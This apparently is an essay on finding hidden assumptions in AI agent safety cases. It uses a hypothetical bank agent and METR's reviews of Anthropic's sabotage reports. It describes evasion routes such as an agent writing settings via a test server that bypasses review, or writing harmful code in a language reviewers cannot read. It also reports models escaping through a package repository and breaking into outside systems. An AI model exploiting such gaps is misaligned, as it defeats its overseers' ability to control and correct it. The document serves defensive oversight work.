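The bank still has to assume that whatever it allows is safe. OpenAI had allowed its agents to use the package repository through which they got out. The default also has to apply everywhere, and Anthropic's default didn't cover its outsourced cybersecurity exercises. People also make exceptions, and an engineer who gives the agent extra access to meet a deadline may forget to remove it.

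The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether somebody called O'Hara could get access to a file. We need to check whether O'Hara has access now, and also whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, or change who is allowed to change them, and so on.

### Checking every access

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The bank's live system doesn't do this, because it accepts whatever settings the nightly script delivers. To follow the principle, the bank would have to make the live system check who wrote the settings. The system could then send any that the agent wrote to the review gate. At least for the test server, the claim that the gate is the only route would no longer depend on the agent's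 habits.

For this to work, the bank needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. If the agent persuades a colleague to run a command, the command will come from an authorised employee, so that pathway remains open. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against relying on the result of an earlier check, because somebody's authority may have changed since. The bank's trust in the test server is an example, since it dates from before the agent had access.

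An access check also doesn't detect whether a permitted action is harmful. The agent is allowed to submit code, so reviewers still have to recognise harmful changes.

### Independent layers

Where the bank must rely on reviewers, it can require two of them to approve each change. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of arrangement to a safe-deposit box with two keys. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it.

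If each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful changes, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent will get past both. But suppose 5 percent of harmful changes are in a programming language that neither reviewer knows well, and both always miss those. If each reviewer still misses 10 percent overall, and their other misses are independent, about 5.3 percent will get past both.

Layers can also share a component. Anthropic's classifiers and their log failed together because they shared one setting. Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, mainly to protect users from one another, but the advice also applies to safeguards.

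Even the 5.3 percent figure depends on what the agent submits. If the agent learned which language the reviewers didn't know, it could write every harmful change in that language, and all of them would get through. A bank that reports 5.3 percent is therefore making another attention assumption, about the kinds of changes the agent will choose. The bank could avoid this assumption by rejecting any change that the reviewers can't read.

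## How reviewers and red teams can find these assumptions

The bank can only deal with an assumption that somebody has noticed, and nobody working on its safety case was thinking about the test server. Reviewers can find some hidden assumptions by questioning what the documents claim, but they will only find others by checking the actual systems.

### What threat modellers write down

Security teams already record some of their assumptions when they build threat models. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, which produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Ninety-one of the modellers were master's students who knew the system well, and five were experts.

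STRIDE is a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. The modeller asks which threats apply to each part of a diagram of how data moves through the system. This can produce far more threats than anyone has time to deal with, so modellers use assumptions to rule some out.

In the study, 58 percent of the students' assumptions and 74 percent of the experts' excluded threats. One such assumption, "Encryption keys are stored safely", excludes every threat that begins with a stolen key. Only about 30 percent of the assumptions stated their effect on the threat model. For 14 assumptions, the researchers couldn't work out the intended effect.

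Only about 9 percent referred to the attacker. One of these was that there was "no point for an attacker" in tampering with registration data, which is an attention assumption. But the low figure doesn't show that such assumptions are rare, because the study could only count what people wrote, and a modeller who never thinks of a threat won't write anything about it.

Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 39 of the students' 602 written assumptions implausible, and one of the experts' 38. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to attackers, although they show who has received and read a document. The proportions may differ in a company, since this was a short exercise on one system and most participants were students.

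The researchers recommend recording each assumption with the threats it excludes, so that a team can reconsider those threats if the assumption fails. They also describe a template by the security engineer Adam Shostack for recording what happens if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up. The makers of SecureDrop, which lets whistleblowers send documents to news organisations, publish their assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them.

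Good records don't make up for a poor diagram. More than a third of the assumptions filled in design details missing from the diagram. If the bank's diagram omits the nightly script, a modeller could carefully check every part of it and never ask about the script.

### Questioning the argument

Intelligence analysts use a procedure called the key assumptions check. A US government handbook from 2009 gives it four steps:

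1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List the premises it needs, including unstated ones.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would stay true in all conditions.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what information would show that they had failed.

The handbook's example is the search for whoever shot and killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. Many people assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a blue Chevrolet, which police had come across more than once during the search.

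To find attention assumptions, a reviewer could take each system that the safety case doesn't mention and complete the sentence "The adversary won't use this because ...". An engineer can check an answer like "it can't write to the system", but "it wouldn't think of it" is an attention assumption. The list of systems should come from network records, permission settings and bills, since the people who wrote the safety case may not remember everything the bank runs.

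There is little evidence on how well the check works. A 2016 RAND study found that US intelligence agencies had no systematic way to judge whether such techniques improved their analysis.

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, starts from an imagined failure rather than from the argument. A leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, and then they take turns reading them out. At the bank, the leader might say, "Harmful code reached the live system last month, and it didn't go through the review gate. How did it get there?" If the leader didn't mention the gate, most people would probably write about reviewers missing something.

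Supporters of the premortem often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying its causes. The 1989 experiments behind this claim measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, but not whether the reasons were correct. In a later experiment by Klein and two colleagues, students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did.

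Lower confidence helps when a team believes its system is "safe anyway", as the people working on the Nimrod did. But a premortem can't supply knowledge that none of its participants have, so the bank should invite the infrastructure engineers who keep the test server running, even if they have never heard of the safety case.

### Searching for defeaters with language models

Reviewers can also go through a safety case claim by claim, looking for defeaters. This is slow, but language models can greatly reduce the work. In CoDefeater, a method published in 2024, reviewers give a model a claim and some context and ask it for defeaters. In an early test on two systems, models found defeaters that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones.

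It is easy to get a long list of defeaters, but people still have to decide which ones are real. A model given only the bank's safety case will mostly produce general ones. Its list may well include the possibility that the gate isn't the only route to the live system, but the model can't check this without seeing the test server's scheduled jobs. The bank should therefore give the model the configuration files as well as the safety case.

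A reviewing model may also share blind spots with the agent, or have misaligned aims of its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the results. Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them, and that staff had done a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest. Developers should report what an automated search skipped, since readers may otherwise assume it covered everything.

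### Walking through an event

Any developer can copy the walk-through that Bowman's team used. The team asked who would see an odd action by the model, whom they would tell, how quickly anyone would respond, whether the alert would page someone, and what would happen automatically.

Suppose the bank imagines its agent changing a settings file on the test server at 6 p.m. on a Friday:

| Question | What the bank learns |
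|---|---|
| What records the change? | The server's log |
| Who reads the record? | A reviewer doing spot checks, next due at 9 a.m. on Monday |
| Whom would the reviewer tell? | The payments team, which thinks the infrastructure team is responsible |
| Who can switch the agent off? | The head of payments |
| When does the harm happen? | At midnight on Friday, when the script copies the settings |

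The reviewer would look 63 hours after the change, but the script would run after six, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't prevent the harm.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of work finds important problems. Bowman and colleagues reported that drafting and reviewing the pilot report led them to revise their threat models substantially. But the work takes a lot of effort, and it will still miss an event on the test server if nobody thinks of one. Choosing locations from an inventory of systems would help with this.

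People also tend to describe what is supposed to happen. If someone had asked OpenAI's staff in advance what they would do about agents using a package repository to reach other systems, they might well have said they would stop the run. When it happened in June 2026, on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

### Planting harmless test events

A more direct way to check a monitoring system is to create a harmless event that should raise an alert, such as a command that looks dangerous but does nothing, and tell as few people as possible. The tester then checks whether the log recorded the event, whether an alert followed, and when somebody responded. Antivirus makers have long used a harmless test file that their products treat as a virus.

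Tests with planted threats can reveal high failure rates. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

Even one or two tests can tell the bank a lot. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10 percent chance that the log is off, and that the monitor catches nine in ten test events when it is on. If one planted event produces no alert, the chance that the log is off rises to

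$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 53\%$$

If a second independent event also produces no alert, it rises to about 92 percent. A monthly test on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms would probably have exposed the missing classifiers within a month or two instead of eleven.

But people are likely to plant tests where they already have monitoring. If the bank has 40 systems and tests five new ones each month, it can test them all in eight months. Choosing five at random each month would leave about a third untested by then.

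A planted event shows whether the alert system works, but it doesn't show what share of real misconduct the monitor would catch. Software engineers faced this problem when they added defects to programs to measure how well testing worked. According to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, critics argued that the added defects were much easier to find than natural ones. METR faced a related problem in 2025, when it considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaviour by models. It dropped the idea because the examples didn't closely match what Anthropic was monitoring for.

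### Briefing red teams differently

A better brief for the bank's red team would describe the harm without specifying the route: "Get an unapproved change into the live system by any means available to the agent." The team should work from the agent's account so it sees the same files and error messages the agent does. The bank could also ask a second team to look only for routes missing from the safety case.

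Red-teamers should record how long they spend on each system, and the bank should compare those hours with its inventory:

| System | What the agent can do there | Hours spent | Routes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository and review gate | Submit code | 160 | 6 |
| Build system | Change settings | 30 | 3 |
| Staff chat | Send messages | 10 | 1 |
| Test server | Write files | 0 | 0 |
| Central log | Write text that the log records | 0 | 0 |

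If a summary gave only the number of routes found, the test server and the central log would look like the safest systems. The hours show that nobody looked at either. The bank needn't divide the time equally, but it should be able to explain why any system got zero hours. It would be a good explanation that the agent has no access to the system, but if nobody thought of checking it, the work isn't finished.

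Red teams should also attack the review processes. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its monitoring of coding agents, its scans of training environments and its code review. METR also thought it would be useful to analyze broadly how Anthropic used AI internally and what opportunities for sabotage this created. Such an analysis would give Anthropic much of the inventory it needs. METR (2026) had red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the major claims of the sabotage report.

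### Estimating what two teams missed

When two teams have searched separately for these assumptions, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some deer, then count how many in the next catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers began using it for inspections in 1992.

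Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of pathways that the two teams find, and $m$ the number that both find. The estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 pathways, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the pathways, there should be about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain unfound.

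This works if the teams search independently and every pathway is equally easy to find. Pathways in real systems vary a great deal. Suppose there are 30, of which 10 are conspicuous and 20 are obscure, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each conspicuous one and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds $9 + 2 = 11$. The expected overlap is

$$10 \times 0.9^2 + 20 \times 0.1^2 = 8.3$$

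and the estimate is therefore about $11^2/8.3 \approx 15$, half the true number. The teams will have found about 14 pathways between them, so they will think they have missed one when they have really missed 16.

The two lists look reassuringly similar because both teams found nearly all the conspicuous pathways. In general, if two independent teams find the same things easy and hard, the estimate is roughly

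$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + c^2}$$

where $N$ is the true number and $c$ is the standard deviation of the chances of discovery divided by their average. The more the pathways differ in salience, the lower the estimate.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of inspections, in which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough to be useful, and even the best one for three inspectors was typically 27 percent too low. A few estimates were far too high, including one that was 15 times the true number. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults, because software inspections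 don't fully meet its assumptions.

Briand and colleagues recommended an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, $k$ teams find $S$ pathways in total, $f_1$ of which only one team found, and the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1$$

With five teams in the example above, we would expect $S$ to be about 18.2 and $f_1$ about 6.6, so the estimate would be about 23. This is still too low, but much better than 15.

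Choosing teams that think differently may help more than changing the formula. Suppose the second team's percentages are reversed, so that it is good at finding the obscure pathways and bad at finding the conspicuous ones. The two-team estimate becomes less accurate, rising to about 77, but the search is much better because the teams together now find about 27 of the 30 pathways. The bank could form one team of security engineers and another of the people who maintain its servers.

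An early study of software inspections shows how easily a bad estimate of the number of defects could go unnoticed. The researchers had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but inspectors who have all missed the same defects will find a low estimate plausible.

Estimates for pathways will probably be less accurate than estimates for defects. The NASA inspectors all had the whole document, whereas a red team may never open the test server. Comparing the teams' lists can't reveal a pathway that no team had any chance of finding. The bank would also have to decide whether two routes through the same script count as one pathway or two. It should therefore keep searching if the lists overlap very little, but shouldn't treat a large overlap as a reason to stop.

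### Outside and internal reviewers

People who didn't write the safety case may question what its writers take for granted. For the 2025 pilot report, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. After METR asked for details, Anthropic changed its answer about training pressure on the model's written reasoning and revised parts of the report.

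METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR had to take many other statements on trust.

The reviewers noticed some places where Anthropic hadn't looked. In 2025, METR pointed out that a model could hold back safety research by steering a team towards the wrong questions, while the report focused on sabotage of particular experiments. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 no longer listed a claim its argument depended on, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. Weaker safeguards at another developer might give Claude more opportunity for sabotage. METR also urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of coding agents from 10 percent of activity to nearly all of it.

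But nothing on METR's 2025 checklist covered where a model would act or which systems were not monitored. METR accepted that ruling out Anthropic's nine pathways was enough to show low overall risk, and in 2026 it accepted the same claim for a list of eight. Anthropic's stress-testing team also agreed with the overall rating in 2025. This agreement is weak evidence that the list was complete, because both sets of reviewers were working from Anthropic's list and, like the two red teams, would tend to miss the same things.

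In its March 2026 review, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during an evaluation, but nobody noticed until August. The January incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but METR was treating the absence of known incidents as reassuring when Anthropic had missed a serious one. METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents if it wanted to cite their absence as evidence.

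Reviewers seem better at finding faults in the evidence than at noticing what is missing. METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the risk that AI would automate research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

The reviewer's independence also matters. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March review, though the only redaction reworded one minor point. In a later pilot covering several companies, the participants had no right to approve the main publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) nevertheless says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

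Reviewers could easily improve their reviews by writing their own list of pathways before they read the developer's. Comparing the two lists would show the developer where they differ and which pathways an outsider thinks of without prompting. Reviewers also need to see the systems. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, so asking for raw material can be more useful than commenting on a finished report.

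### Stating the premise and watching for its failure

Once reviewers have found an attention assumption that the developer can't remove, the safety case should state it as a claim. The bank's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No more than about one in twenty harmful attempts will go through the test server |
| Basis | Judgement, since nobody has observed the agent attempting harm |
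| What it excludes | Red-teaming of the test server |
| If it is false | The bank can't claim to stop nine in ten harmful changes |
| Person responsible | The head of infrastructure |
| Next review | In three months, or when a signpost appears |

Written out like this, the assumption looks weak, and a manager might reasonably ask why the agent needs access to the server. If the bank then removes that access, it can delete the entry. Anthropic's February 2026 report at least has a place for such statements, since it follows the eight pathways with about a page on "Other pathways".

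Signposts should appear before the harm does. The bank can't watch for changes in the agent's preferences, but it can watch for changes in what the agent knows, what it can reach and what gets in its way:

| Signpost | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the nightly script | Suspend its access to the test server and read its recent work |
| Somebody gives the agent access to another system | Add the system to the inventory and repeat the walk-through |
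| The gate starts rejecting much more of the agent's ordinary work | Check whether the agent is looking for a way round it |
| A planted event produces no alert | Treat recent silence from that system as uninformative |
| A red team finds a route that isn't on the list | Search again, with a different team |
| The bank replaces the agent with a new model | Treat the assumption as untested |

Each signpost needs somebody who will notice it and has the authority to act. The bank also has to check that it can detect the signpost. If the test server's log records only changes to files, the agent could open the script every day and the log wouldn't show it.

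Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 similarly listed the claims that determine whether its conclusions still apply to new models. The claim about other developers that METR found missing belonged on that list. It would also make a good signpost, because Anthropic could find out when another developer started using Claude at scale long before it could tell whether the model had done any harm there.
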